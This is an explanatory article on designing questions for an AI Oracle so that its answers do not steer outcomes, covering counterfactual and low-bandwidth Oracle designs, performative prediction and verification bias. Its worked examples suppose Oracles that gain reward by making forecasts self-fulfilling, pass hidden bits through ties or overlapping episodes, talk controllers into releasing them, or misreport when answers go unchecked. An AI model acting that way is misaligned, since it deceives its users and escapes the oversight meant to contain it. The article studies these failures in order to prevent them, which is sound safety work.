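# Top-answer-preserving questions: choosing questions for an AI Oracle whose answers do not shift the outcome

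## What an AI Oracle is and how an answer can change the outcome

An AI Oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its answers affect the world only when people read them and act on them. AI safety researchers took up the idea as a way to get useful work from a system far more capable than its users without letting it act on its own. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

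The main attraction of an Oracle is that it looks easier to make safe than an AI that acts. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about what a safe acting AI looks like, because each would build in its own values. They could all agree that a safe Oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Designers would then not have to write a whole system of human values into the machine, which is most of the difficulty in making an AI safe.

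That argument uses the word "accurately" as if every question had one accurate answer, which the Oracle either gives or fails to give. Many questions about the future do not have a single accurate answer, because the Oracle's answer is one of the causes of what happens.

### The channel that confinement leaves open

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined Oracle can influence the people who read its answers. Their dramatic example is an Oracle that knows enough to talk its controllers into giving it more control. They also mention a milder example, already common when they wrote, of news aggregators influencing readers with stories that reinforce what they already think.

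An answer can change events without any persuasion of that sort, even if the forecaster who gives it is sincere. Announcing an answer can make it more likely to be right, in which case it is self-fulfilling, or less likely, in which case it is self-defeating. If a trusted forecaster announces that petrol stations will run dry by the weekend, drivers fill their tanks on Thursday and the stations run dry. If the forecaster announces that the coast road will jam on Saturday morning, enough people leave on Friday or take the inland route to prevent the jam.

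This problem is not specific to AI. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces it to a long argument over whether anyone can predict social events once the prediction is public, with contributions from Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, Robert Merton in 1948 and Karl Popper in 1957. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts.

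The predictor doesn't need to be clever either. In an online experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people chose five times between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box always held one dollar. The second held three dollars if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. No algorithm made the predictions. The system always predicted "one box" for one group and "both" for the other, and participants learned the prediction only after choosing. The share of correct predictions still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, and the rise came from the group whose system always predicted "both".

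People in that group may have switched partly because the second box was empty every time, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing. The five-round study is therefore weak evidence about whether people defer to machines (the paper's other studies address that more directly). But it is a clear example of a fixed, arbitrary prediction becoming more accurate because people adapted to conditions that depended on the prediction.

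### Why a reward for accuracy can favour the wrong answer

So far the influence is a side effect. It becomes a problem of incentives once the designers reward the system for being right.

Take the petrol stations again, with invented numbers. The Oracle can answer "shortage" or "no shortage", and it scores one point if its answer turns out to be correct and zero otherwise. If it stays silent, the chance of a shortage is 10%. If it announces "no shortage", drivers carry on as usual, the chance stays at 10%, and the answer scores 0.9 points on average. If it announces "shortage", queues form within hours, the chance rises to 95%, and the answer scores 0.95 on average. An Oracle that picks the higher-scoring answer will therefore announce a shortage that probably would not have happened otherwise. It can do this without malice, because its score depends on what happens after the announcement.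 Its record will later look excellent, since the shortages it announces usually happen.

Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reach the same conclusion by diagramming which quantities affect which. An answer affects the reward directly, when someone compares it with the outcome, and indirectly, when people read it and change the outcome as a result. The indirect route gives a question-answering system an incentive to influence the world, and more freedom in wording gives it more ways to do so. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that an Oracle with a lot of this freedom may well choose a phrasing that makes its answer come true. He adds that for some questions, users want an answer that helps prevent what it predicts. Someone who asks an Oracle to identify future risks hopes that people will heed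 the warning and prevent the harm, but a reward based only on accuracy would count that warning as an error.

In the petrol example, both answers are also likely to come true once announced, so the slight difference in score hides a much larger difference for the drivers. Heitzig treats having more than one such answer as the main danger. If a prediction only has to be correct after it is announced, several predictions usually qualify, and whatever rule the system uses to choose among them gives it some discretion over events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive "Scientist AI", concedes that even such a system may in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. This undercuts the claim that all parties could agree on a safe Oracle, because they might agree that it should be accurate and still care a great deal about which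 of two accurate answers it gives.

One response is to remove the Oracle's motive to influence outcomes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which develops the current form of the Scientist AI proposal. They describe earlier Oracle work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence, and propose instead to train the predictor so that it is very unlikely to acquire preferences in the first place. The effects of releasing a prediction are never used as a reward in training, so the predictor is "disinterested", meaning that it does not care which outcomes its predictions bring about. Their safety result depends on assumptions about the training process, and they give requirements but no algorithm for one important component, which converts raw text into labelled statements. Even if all of this works,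 the predictions can still influence outcomes. Drivers will still queue for petrol when a sincere predictor forecasts a shortage. Heitzig regards that influence as the reason for consulting an Oracle at all, since people ask in order to act on the answer.

### From the 2012 proposal to two designs

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an Oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It reviewed a range of methods for controlling one and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In July 2016 Armstrong posted a first draft of a more constructive paper. In *Three Oracle designs*, Armstrong (2016) provisionally named the designs the Counterfactually Unread Agent, the Verified Selective Agent and the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent. According to the draft's abstract, the first two still worked when the implementation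 was slightly imperfect, but the third did not. The paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke came out in November 2017 and was last revised in June 2018. It keeps the draft's title and presents the two designs that matter here.

Both designs divide the Oracle's work into episodes. An episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward, after which the operators reset the Oracle. The reward is a number that measures how well the answer did, and the Oracle aims to maximise only the current episode's reward. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the work, asked whether it simply assumed that the AI would play nice. Armstrong replied that the designers give the Oracle its reward, so they can in theory define it to cover a single episode and train the system in the same way. Whether such training would produce a system indifferent to everything after the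 episode is an open empirical question, but both designs assume it would.

Another commenter worried that an Oracle might treat its own harmful output as evidence that similar Oracles before it had also produced harmful outputs, and that one of them was already free and about to release this one. Limiting the Oracle's reward to one episode doesn't obviously rule that out, because the release could come before the episode ends.

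The designers of a counterfactual Oracle reward it only when a rare random event, called an erasure, hides its answer from everyone and an automatic system scores it. Otherwise the reward is zero, and the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The answer with the highest reward is therefore the one that best describes a world in which nobody read it.

The low-bandwidth Oracle chooses its answer from a short list fixed in advance by the user, whom Armstrong and O'Rorke call Alice. Alice reads the answer, waits for the outcome and then gives the reward. The 2017 version called this design "on-policy" because the Oracle's estimates concern the world it actually expects to see.

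Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle that is trying to escape, so they restrict the list of answers it can choose from. A short reply leaves little room for a manipulative message. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits of information, whereas a page of free text could carry almost any message. The restriction excludes fewer useful answers than it might seem to, since most possible strings of characters would be useless as answers anyway. Alice cannot know how short a reply must be to be safe, and she may end up with a much smaller list than she would like.

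The list of allowed answers also defines part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. Alice can describe her scoring rule in a message, or she can let a sufficiently capable Oracle work out how she is likely to score. The second option lets her ask for things that she would recognise on sight but could not specify beforehand.

To judge an answer's effect, we compare the world after it with the world that would have followed if the Oracle had said nothing. Saying nothing is called the blank answer, written ∅, and the world that follows it is called the silent world. In the petrol example, the silent world has a 10% chance of a shortage.

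Alice can get more out of short lists by asking several questions in a row, provided that she ends each episode before starting the next. Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrate the danger of overlapping episodes with a hundred doors, where one hides a prize and the rest hide traps. Alice might ask one Oracle for the first digit of the right door and another for the second, so that each has only ten possible answers. But she can't reward either Oracle until she has both digits and has opened a door, so the episodes overlap and the two short replies can act as parts of one longer message. The safe version has ten doors with ten more behind each. A sign behind the correct first door confirms the first answer, and Alice rewards the Oracle before she asks about the second door.

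### Why the low-bandwidth Oracle needs carefully chosen questions

The two designs call for different kinds of questions. Questions for the counterfactual Oracle must be precise enough for an automatic system to score the answers without help. They can be questions whose answers would change the outcome if announced, because that Oracle is never rewarded for an answer that someone has read.

The low-bandwidth Oracle has no such protection. Alice always reads its answer before its reward is settled, and what she does next may affect the thing she asked about. Limiting the Oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent this. In the petrol example, a one-bit answer was enough to empty the petrol stations. Alice can still control which question she asks and how she scores the answer.

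Armstrong and O'Rorke say the best questions for this design are those whose outcome does not depend on whether anyone knows the answer. They also accept questions with a weaker property, which they call top-answer-preserving, meaning that the best answer on the list stays the same whether or not the Oracle announces it. The worst questions let the Oracle make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

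Most practical questions lie between those extremes, and it is often hard to tell at a glance where. These six cover much of the range. Does this patient already have the disease? Which stock will rise most? Who will win the election? What profit will a company make? Which research project should a funder support? How likely is a start-up to succeed?

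## The definition of a top-answer-preserving question, and how to test for it

To sort those six questions, Alice needs an exact statement of what it means for the best answer to stay the same. Armstrong and O'Rorke give one in Definition 2 of their paper. Let L be the list of allowed answers and R(a) the reward that answer a earns. The top answer is the one with the highest expected reward if the Oracle says nothing:

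top answer = argmax over a in L of E(R(a) | ∅)

E stands for the expected value, the vertical bar for "given that", and argmax for whichever a makes the expression after it largest. A question is top-answer-preserving if the same answer also has the highest expected reward when the Oracle answers. The 2017 version of the paper has this formula for the second half:

top answer = argmax over a in L of E(R(a) | a)

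Here each answer's expected reward is an estimate for the case where the Oracle has just given that very answer.

A counterfactual Oracle gives the answer that the first formula picks out, and a low-bandwidth Oracle gives the answer that the second picks out. A top-answer-preserving question is therefore one on which the two designs would give the same answer, given the same list and reward rule. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) depicts the counterfactual design as two linked copies of the world, a real one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which they don't. The reward comes only from the counterfactual copy, so the Oracle gains nothing by influencing the real one.

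### Scoring an answer in a world where the Oracle said something else

Let S(a | b) be the expected reward that answer a would earn if the Oracle announced b, with b = ∅ when the Oracle is silent. In the petrol example, S(shortage | ∅) is 0.1 and S(shortage | shortage) is 0.95. S(no shortage | shortage) is 0.05, because "no shortage" would be right only one time in twenty after the Oracle announced a shortage. The question is not top-answer-preserving, because the top answer is "no shortage" when the Oracle is silent and "shortage" when it answers.

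The bar in S(a | b) has to refer to what the announcement causes, unlike the usual bar in probability. Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a cup, and the Oracle can see it through a camera. Alice puts heads at 50%. When the Oracle says "heads", she will raise that to nearly 100%, although the announcement did nothing to the coin. If S counted this jump, every well-informed Oracle would appear to have a large influence over settled facts. So S(a | b) holds fixed everything the Oracle already knows and changes only what it announces. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) also treats influence as the result of an intervention, in this case deploying a particular predictor. Its "decoupled performative risk" is the expected error of one predictor on the data that result from deploying another. This is S(a | b) with penalties in place of rewards.

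Statisticians use a similar notation for medical treatments. They write Y¹ for how a patient would fare with the treatment and Y⁰ for how the same patient would fare without it, and call the pair "potential outcomes" because only one of them happens. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, apply the idea to predictions that guide public services, such as the risk that a jobseeker stays unemployed with or without a training course. For an Oracle, the announcement corresponds to the treatment. Each possible announcement b has its own potential outcome, and S(a | b) is the average reward a would earn if that outcome occurred.

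After the Oracle announces b, Alice sees one outcome. If her reward rule is mechanical, she can work out what every answer on the list would have earned in that world, but she never sees the worlds that would have followed the other announcements. If the rule only makes sense for the answer she acted on, as it may when she asks for advice, some values of S(a | b) are undefined until she extends the rule to the other answers.

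In this notation, Armstrong and O'Rorke's best questions are those where S(a | b) equals S(a | ∅) for every a and b. Such questions may be called answer-independent. Zezulka and Genin give the example of a weather forecast, which helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella but doesn't change the weather. The answer to an answer-independent question can therefore still be very useful, since people can change their plans as much as they like as long as they don't affect what determines the score.

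For Armstrong and O'Rorke, the worst questions are those where S(b | ∅) is low and S(b | b) is high for some answer b, such as asking which stocks will rise. Whether any of these questions can also be top-answer-preserving depends on how one reads the words "when the Oracle answers".

### Three readings that give different verdicts

Those words don't specify which answer the Oracle has announced while Alice compares the candidates. The following example shows the difference this makes, using invented numbers that do not come from Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper. Neighbours are choosing between two Saturdays, a and b, for a street party, and they tend to choose whichever date the Oracle names. The Oracle scores one point if it names the date they settle on.

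| | Oracle silent | Oracle announces a | Oracle announces b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of a | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward of b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The top answer is a, with 0.6 in the silent world.

On what we can call the own-world reading, Alice scores each answer in the world where the Oracle announces it. S(a | a) is 0.9 and S(b | b) is 0.8, so the top answer is still a and the question passes. The 2017 formula uses this reading, which is the right one for predicting what a reward-maximising Oracle will say, because these are the rewards the Oracle can choose between.

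On the every-world reading, the top answer has to score highest after every announcement the Oracle could make. The street-party question fails, because after the Oracle announces b, b scores 0.8 and a only 0.2. This reading is closer to the 2017 version's remark that the Oracle's answer to a top-answer-preserving question "doesn't determine the outcome". In the street-party example the answer very nearly does determine it, since announcing b raises b's chances from 0.4 to 0.8.

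The average reading weights each announcement by how often the Oracle would make it. If the Oracle announces b with probability q, then date a scores 0.9 − 0.7q on average and date b scores 0.1 + 0.7q. Date a stays ahead as long as q is below 4/7, or about 57%. Whether the question passes therefore depends partly on how the Oracle behaves, which is awkward for Alice because she wants to choose her question before she knows that. If she requires date a to stay ahead for every possible q, she is using the every-world reading again.

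With three or more answers, a question can pass the every-world reading and fail the own-world one, so the every-world reading is not simply the stricter of the two. Suppose answers x, y and z score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the silent world and also when the Oracle announces x. When it announces y they score 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and when it announces z they score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Answer x has the highest score in all four cases, so the question passes the every-world reading. It fails the own-world reading because a reward-maximising Oracle will announce y, which earns it 0.45, whereas announcing x earns it only 0.4.

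In the 2017 formula, the definition determines what a reward-maximising Oracle says, but it doesn't limit how much the answer can influence the outcome. A question can even be top-answer-preserving and belong to the worst class. Suppose a scores 0.99 whether or not the Oracle announces it, while b scores 0.01 if the Oracle stays silent and 0.98 if it announces b. The Oracle will say a, as it should, but saying b would earn it only 0.01 less reward and would expose Alice to an outcome that was almost impossible before the Oracle spoke.

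Perdomo and colleagues draw a related distinction. A predictor is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest expected error in the world that results from its own use, which matches the own-world reading. It is "performatively stable" if no other predictor would have done better in that same world. In the street-party example, a and b are both stable, but only a is optimal.

They illustrate the gap with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast. In one version that their model allows, the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. A forecaster who ignores this influence says 70%. The stable forecast is 75%, and the optimal one is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Exaggerating raises the expected score because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore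 easier to predict.

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stable points approximate optimal ones well under certain assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues prove a result of this kind for predictors that can vary smoothly and penalties that grow steeply enough with error. Such results are less reassuring for a short list of answers, because there may be no answer between date a and date b to serve as an approximation.

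### A test that works on every reading

Alice doesn't have to choose between the readings if she asks questions where influence is small compared with the gap between the answers. The test below is not in Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper either, but it needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

The lead is the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best answers in the silent world. The shift is the most that any announcement can change any answer's expected reward. If the lead is more than twice the shift, the top answer is preserved on all three readings.

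To see why, let t be the top answer and a any other answer. No announcement can lower t's score below S(t | ∅) minus the shift, or raise a's score above S(a | ∅) plus the shift. S(t | ∅) exceeds S(a | ∅) by at least the lead, so if the lead is more than twice the shift, t's score stays above a's. This holds whether Alice scores t and a after different announcements, as the own-world reading requires, scores both after the same announcement, or averages over many.

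Suppose t scores 0.7 and its only rival 0.3, and no announcement can change either score by more than 0.15. The lead of 0.4 is more than twice the maximum shift, so the question passes. In the worst case t falls to 0.55 and the rival rises to 0.45, which leaves t still ahead. The street-party question has a lead of 0.2 and a shift of 0.4, so it fails the test by a wide margin, although it passes on the own-world reading. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a question that fails may still be top-answer-preserving, and Alice has to look more closely.

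The factor of two allows for the top answer's score falling while its rival's rises. If Alice is confident that announcing the top answer won't make it less likely to be right, a reward-maximising Oracle will choose it whenever its lead exceeds the shift, because only a rise in the rival's score could close the gap.

### Ties and reward rules

The definition equates two argmaxes, which assumes that each picks out a single answer. Perdomo and colleagues break ties arbitrarily in their own setting. That is harmless in a proof but less so with an Oracle, because whoever breaks the tie gets to choose the answer. If two dates for the party are equally likely in the silent world and announcements have no effect, Alice loses no accuracy whichever date the Oracle gives, but the Oracle can use the choice to send one bit of its own choosing. If announcements have even a tiny effect, that effect alone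 settles the answer. A tied question has a lead of zero, so it cannot pass the lead-and-shift test.

Alice could merge the tied answers into one, or add a small bonus for whichever comes first on the list. The bonus works only if it is larger than any difference the announcement makes.

Near-ties call for a look at the reward rule as well, because the property belongs to a question and its reward rule together. Suppose Alice asks how many people will come to a public talk, and the allowed answers are 20, 40 and 60. A prediction of a large audience attracts some extra people. These invented numbers give the chance of each outcome:

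| The Oracle announces | 20 come | 40 come | 60 come |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 60 | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Suppose Alice awards one point for an exact match and nothing otherwise. The top answer in the silent world is 20, with an expected reward of 0.4. But announcing 60 has an expected reward of 0.45, so the Oracle says 60 and the question is not top-answer-preserving.

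Now suppose she also gives half a point for an answer that is one step off. The top answer in the silent world becomes 40, with an expected score of 0.65, against 0.55 for 20 and 0.45 for 60. When each answer is scored in its own world, 40 scores 0.675, 60 scores 0.575 and 20 scores 0.55, so the Oracle says 40. It is also the best answer after every announcement in the table. The talk, the list and the audience's reactions haven't changed, but partial credit has made the question top-answer-preserving on every reading. Armstrong and O'Rorke use stock rankings to illustrate how much the reward rule matters.

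Partial credit won't always help, and neither will a proper scoring rule, the standard remedy for dishonest forecasts. This is a reward formula under which forecasters do best by reporting their true expectation, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows with proofs and simulations that when the report affects the outcome, such rules can reward experts for manipulating it. The paper also constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive, in a model where the user can audit the expert. So for some questions Alice can fix the problem by changing the reward formula instead of the question.

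### Whether Alice can check a question before asking it

To check the definition directly, Alice would have to find the top answer in the silent world. That seems to require knowing how likely each answer is, and if she knew that, she would hardly need an Oracle.

But she can often bound the influence of an answer without knowing which answer is right. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) develops a measure of this kind for digital platforms. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change that any of the firm's available actions could cause in its users' data. An investigator can estimate an action's effect from an experiment or existing data, without modelling the market or knowing the firm's aims. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm's performative power limits how much more it can gain by steering people than by only learning from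 the data it already has. The lead-and-shift test uses the same idea, but its shift is the largest change in expected reward rather than an average over people.

This is difficult to apply to an Oracle because measuring the effect of one action gives a lower bound on performative power, while Alice needs an upper bound on the shift. An experiment can therefore prove a question unsafe more easily than safe. To find an upper bound, she has to look at who will hear the answer and what they could do about it.

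Suppose only 30 drivers hear the petrol forecast, and they tell nobody. They can fill at most 30 tanks. That changes the outcome only if the stations would otherwise have come within 30 tanks of running dry, or only just run dry. If Alice thinks there is a 2% chance of that, she can estimate that the shift is at most 0.02, even if she has no idea whether a shortage is coming.

But the expectations in the definition are the Oracle's, and the Oracle may know exactly how much petrol each station has. About one time in fifty, such an Oracle will see that the outcome is close enough that its answer could change it. The rest of the time, it will see that the announcement makes no difference. Alice's 2% is therefore best understood as a limit on how often the top answer can fail to be preserved, not as a guarantee about the particular question she is asking.

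The lead is harder to estimate. Alice only needs to know how large it is, not which answer is ahead, and similar past questions may give her a rough idea. If the shift is zero, any lead is enough, which is a good practical reason to prefer answer-independent questions.

Past data can also help estimate the shift, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that a record of predictions and outcomes is not enough, in general, to work out what the predictions caused. It can be enough in some cases, such as when predictions come in discrete steps and the underlying facts vary smoothly. A jump in outcomes where the prediction jumps is then a sign of influence. Answers from a short list come in steps, so this case may sometimes apply to a low-bandwidth Oracle. Someone must still have kept the predictions, a point that the 2023 review *Performative Prediction* makes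 about data collection generally.

Even a good estimate of the shift can go out of date. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same predictor twice produces the same distribution of outcomes both times. Zezulka and Genin describe an invented case where this assumption fails. Modellers quietly lower the risk scores of unemployed women in Graz so that caseworkers will offer them training. The caseworkers notice that the scores have drifted, stop trusting them and respond differently. An Oracle could instead gain trust. If its first ten answers turn out well, many more people will act on the eleventh, and the shift will be larger than Alice measured at the beginning.

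For some questions, no useful bound on the forecast's influence is available. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that forecasters can ignore their own influence when it is small enough, but that stable predictions may be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can bound the effect in advance. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, even when influence is bounded, a designer can push reported probabilities as close as desired to self-consistent ones only when there are two possible outcomes.

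### What the property does not promise

A top-answer-preserving question can still get a false answer. The top answer is only the best on the list, and on a list of ten it might have a 15% chance of being right. Announcing the answer can also make it less likely to be true. Suppose the coast road has a 90% chance of jamming on Saturday if the Oracle says nothing. If it announces a jam, some people change their plans and the chance falls to 30%. If it announces a clear road, the chance stays at 90%. "Jam" scores 0.3 when announced and "clear" scores 0.1, so the top answer is preserved on the own-world reading, but the Oracle will be wrong 70% of the time. The question fails on the every-world reading, since "clear" is the better answer once the Oracle has announced a jam. The problem is milder for numerical forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues found in a toy simulation that the highest-scoring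 forecast often missed the true probability by more than 5 to 10%.

An answer can still do harm even if the question has this property and passes every test above. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the scores to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients' risk low.

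Suppose the Oracle is asked "Will this patient survive?", and the chance of "yes" in the silent world is 95%. If the Oracle says "yes", the doctors send the patient home and the chance of survival falls to 80%. If it says "no", they take extra care and the chance rises to 97%. The lead is 0.9 and the shift is 0.15, so the question easily passes the lead-and-shift test. The Oracle says "yes" and is usually right, but 15 more of every hundred such patients die than if it had stayed silent.

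Zezulka and Genin make a similar point about self-fulfilling predictions. If caseworkers deny training to jobseekers whom a model labels high-risk, the label comes true, and guarding against the consequences of errors won't help because there is no error. Whether an answer remains the top one after it is announced depends on the ranking of rewards, so Alice has to ask separately what people will do with the answer and whether she wants them to do it.

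The property also doesn't guarantee that the Oracle seeks reward. It concerns only the question and the reward rule, so a badly trained Oracle could still give any answer on the list. The 2017 version also discusses an Oracle that puts a very small value on later episodes or on other Oracles, and so might accept a slightly worse score now to pass on information. Armstrong suggests shortening the list further, choosing questions that don't depend on Alice's actions, and avoiding questions with several close candidates for the top answer. An honest answer should earn nearly the maximum reward, and any other answer much less.

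By the lead-and-shift test, an Oracle that announces anything other than the top answer loses at least the lead minus twice the shift. In the example with a lead of 0.4 and a shift of 0.15, the loss is at least 0.1 points. For the pneumonia question it is at least 0.6, so an Oracle with a slight interest in later episodes would have little reason to say "no", even though "no" would save more patients.

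## A question about the past: does this patient already have the disease?

Suppose a patient comes to a clinic with a suspicious lump, and 70% of patients with similar lumps turn out to have cancer. Alice asks the Oracle whether this patient has cancer today, and it may answer "yes" or "no". The lump is already either cancerous or not, whatever the Oracle answers.

An earlier version of the Oracles paper, which Armstrong wrote alone, gives this kind of question as its example of a top-answer-preserving one: "questions about past events that are resolved but not yet known". The 2018 revision has no such example beside the definition. Questions like this can also have the stronger property of being answer-independent, depending on how Alice finds out whether the Oracle was right.

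### Why settled facts are the clearest safe case

Suppose the clinic takes a biopsy from every patient with a lump, whatever the Oracle says, and the biopsy is always accurate. The Oracle earns one point if its answer matches the biopsy result in the patient's record. "Yes" has an expected score of 0.7 and "no" has an expected score of 0.3. These scores are the same whether the Oracle stays silent, announces "yes" or announces "no". The patient may cancel a holiday or write a will after hearing the answer, but neither changes the biopsy result.

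The general argument takes one line. Let r stand for a possible entry in the record, and R(a, r) for the reward that answer a earns if the entry is r. Then

S(a | b) = sum over r of P(r | b) × R(a, r)

where P(r | b) is the chance of entry r once the Oracle has announced b. The announcement appears only in P(r | b). If it has no effect on the record, S(a | b) is the same for every b, including the blank answer, and the shift is zero.

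This holds for any reward rule that uses only the answer and the record, including rules that give partial credit. It also holds however much the Oracle knows. Where Alice assigns a probability of 70%, an Oracle that has studied the scans may assign 99% or 2%, but the announcement still doesn't affect the scores. With the petrol stations, by contrast, Alice could only limit how often a well-informed Oracle would find that its answer mattered.

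The argument requires the record to be independent of the announcement, and a fact being already fixed doesn't guarantee that. Alice settles the reward after the Oracle announces its answer, so the reward can depend on what happens after the announcement even when the question is about the past.

### How a settled fact can still produce the wrong answer

Biopsies are unpleasant and cost money, so the clinic decides to use the Oracle to avoid some of them. If the Oracle says "yes", the patient has a biopsy. If it says "no", the patient goes home and the clinic records "healthy". If the Oracle says nothing, the clinic follows its old practice and takes a biopsy. The expected rewards are now:

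| | Oracle silent | Oracle announces "yes" | Oracle announces "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of "yes" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Expected reward of "no" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The top answer in the silent world is "yes". But an Oracle that says "yes" earns 0.7 on average, while one that says "no" is certain to earn 1, because nobody will check. A reward-maximising Oracle therefore says "no", and the question is not top-answer-preserving.

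It will do the same for a patient who is 99% likely to have cancer, because 1 is still more than 0.99. The Oracle sends home every patient it has any doubt about, and the clinic's files show that it has never been wrong. Of every 100 patients like the one in the example, 70 have untreated cancer.

The result looks different, though no better, if the clinic's old practice was to take no biopsies at all. Silence then also leads to an entry of "healthy", so "no" is the top answer in the silent world and remains the top answer when the Oracle gives it. On the own-world reading the question passes, with an answer that is wrong 70% of the time. The definition compares rewards, so it can't reveal that the rewards measure the wrong thing. (The every-world reading does fail this question, because "yes" is the better answer after a "yes" has led to a biopsy.)

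Missed cancers are often found later, so it helps if Alice waits long enough before she settles the reward. Let m be the chance that a missed cancer appears in the record by then. "No" now scores 1 − 0.7m, and "yes" beats it only if m is above about 43%. For a patient whose chance of cancer is 55%, m has to be above 82%, so waiting works best for the patients who were most likely to have cancer.

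A predictor can go wrong in a similar way even if it isn't rewarded for being believed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the footage may look just as it would if the diamond were still there. A system that has learned only to predict the footage gives the same prediction in both cases. Similarly, a system that has learned to predict the clinic's files will predict "healthy" for patients whom nobody is going to examine.

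### Verification bias and how to remove it

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the more reliable test used to check it. In prostate cancer screening, a well-known case, doctors have mostly taken biopsies from men with high blood levels of PSA, a protein the prostate makes. Many cancers in men with low levels went uncounted, so the PSA test appeared to detect a larger share of cancers than it did.

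A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test flags 60 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors take biopsies from all 150 people it flags and from a random tenth of the other 850. That tenth contains about 4 sick patients and 81 healthy ones. Among the people with biopsies, 64 are sick and the test flagged 60 of them, so the test seems to catch 94% of cases when it really catches 60%. But it seems to clear only 47% of healthy people when it really clears 90%.

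Here the doctors can correct the figures by counting each biopsied person from the unflagged group ten times. The 4 sick patients then stand for 40 and the 81 healthy ones for 810, which gives the true totals. This works because the doctors chose that tenth of the group at random. If they had picked the people who looked most unwell, multiplying by ten would have given the wrong totals.

Alice can use the same correction in her reward rule. Suppose every "yes" leads to a biopsy, as does a random tenth of the "no" answers. She gives one point for a "yes" that the biopsy confirms, ten points for a "no" that it confirms, and nothing otherwise. For the patient with a 70% chance of cancer, "yes" scores 0.7 on average and "no" scores 0.1 × 0.3 × 10, which is 0.3. The Oracle would get the same average scores if everyone had a biopsy and each correct answer earned one point.

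Leaving unexamined patients out of the scoring creates the opposite problem. If only a "yes" leads to a biopsy and an unchecked "no" scores zero, the Oracle does best by saying "yes" about everyone, even a patient with a 1% chance of cancer.

The most reliable remedy is to decide whom to check without regard to the answer. The clinic can check everyone, or hold a lottery before the Oracle answers and give rewards only for the patients it selects. With a one-in-ten lottery, the expected rewards for the patient in the example are 0.07 for "yes" and 0.03 for "no". The gap is smaller but the order is right, and Alice can multiply all the rewards by ten if she wants the original gap back. Doctors remain free to act on the Oracle's answer for every other patient. They must still take biopsies from the selected patients after a "no", however, and this may be hard to justify for an invasive test.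 (Erasure avoids that conflict by hiding the answer before anyone can act on it.)

Even if every patient has a biopsy, the Oracle's answer can still influence the recorded result. If a "yes" leads to immediate treatment and the biopsy comes a month later, the treatment may have destroyed the tumour, and the record will then contradict a correct answer. The clinic should take the sample before it asks the Oracle, and the question should name that date. A pathologist who knows the answer may also lean towards it when a slide is hard to read. The laboratory can prevent this by not telling the pathologist the answer. With both precautions, Alice has good grounds for treating the question as answer-independent.

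### Testing forecasters on questions that are already resolved

Developers who use language models to forecast events can test them faster on past events than on future ones. They can score thousands of answers about last year's elections in an afternoon, whereas they would have to wait a year to score answers about next year's. They can also train a model on past events by rewarding it for assigning high probabilities to things that happened. The model's answers can't change last year's results, so the outcomes used to score it are answer-independent.

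Such a test measures forecasting ability only if the model doesn't already have access to the results. They may be in its training data, particularly if its developers added text from after the official cutoff date. A search tool can also reveal them. A web page from before the event may contain a later correction or a link to newer headlines, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened afterwards.

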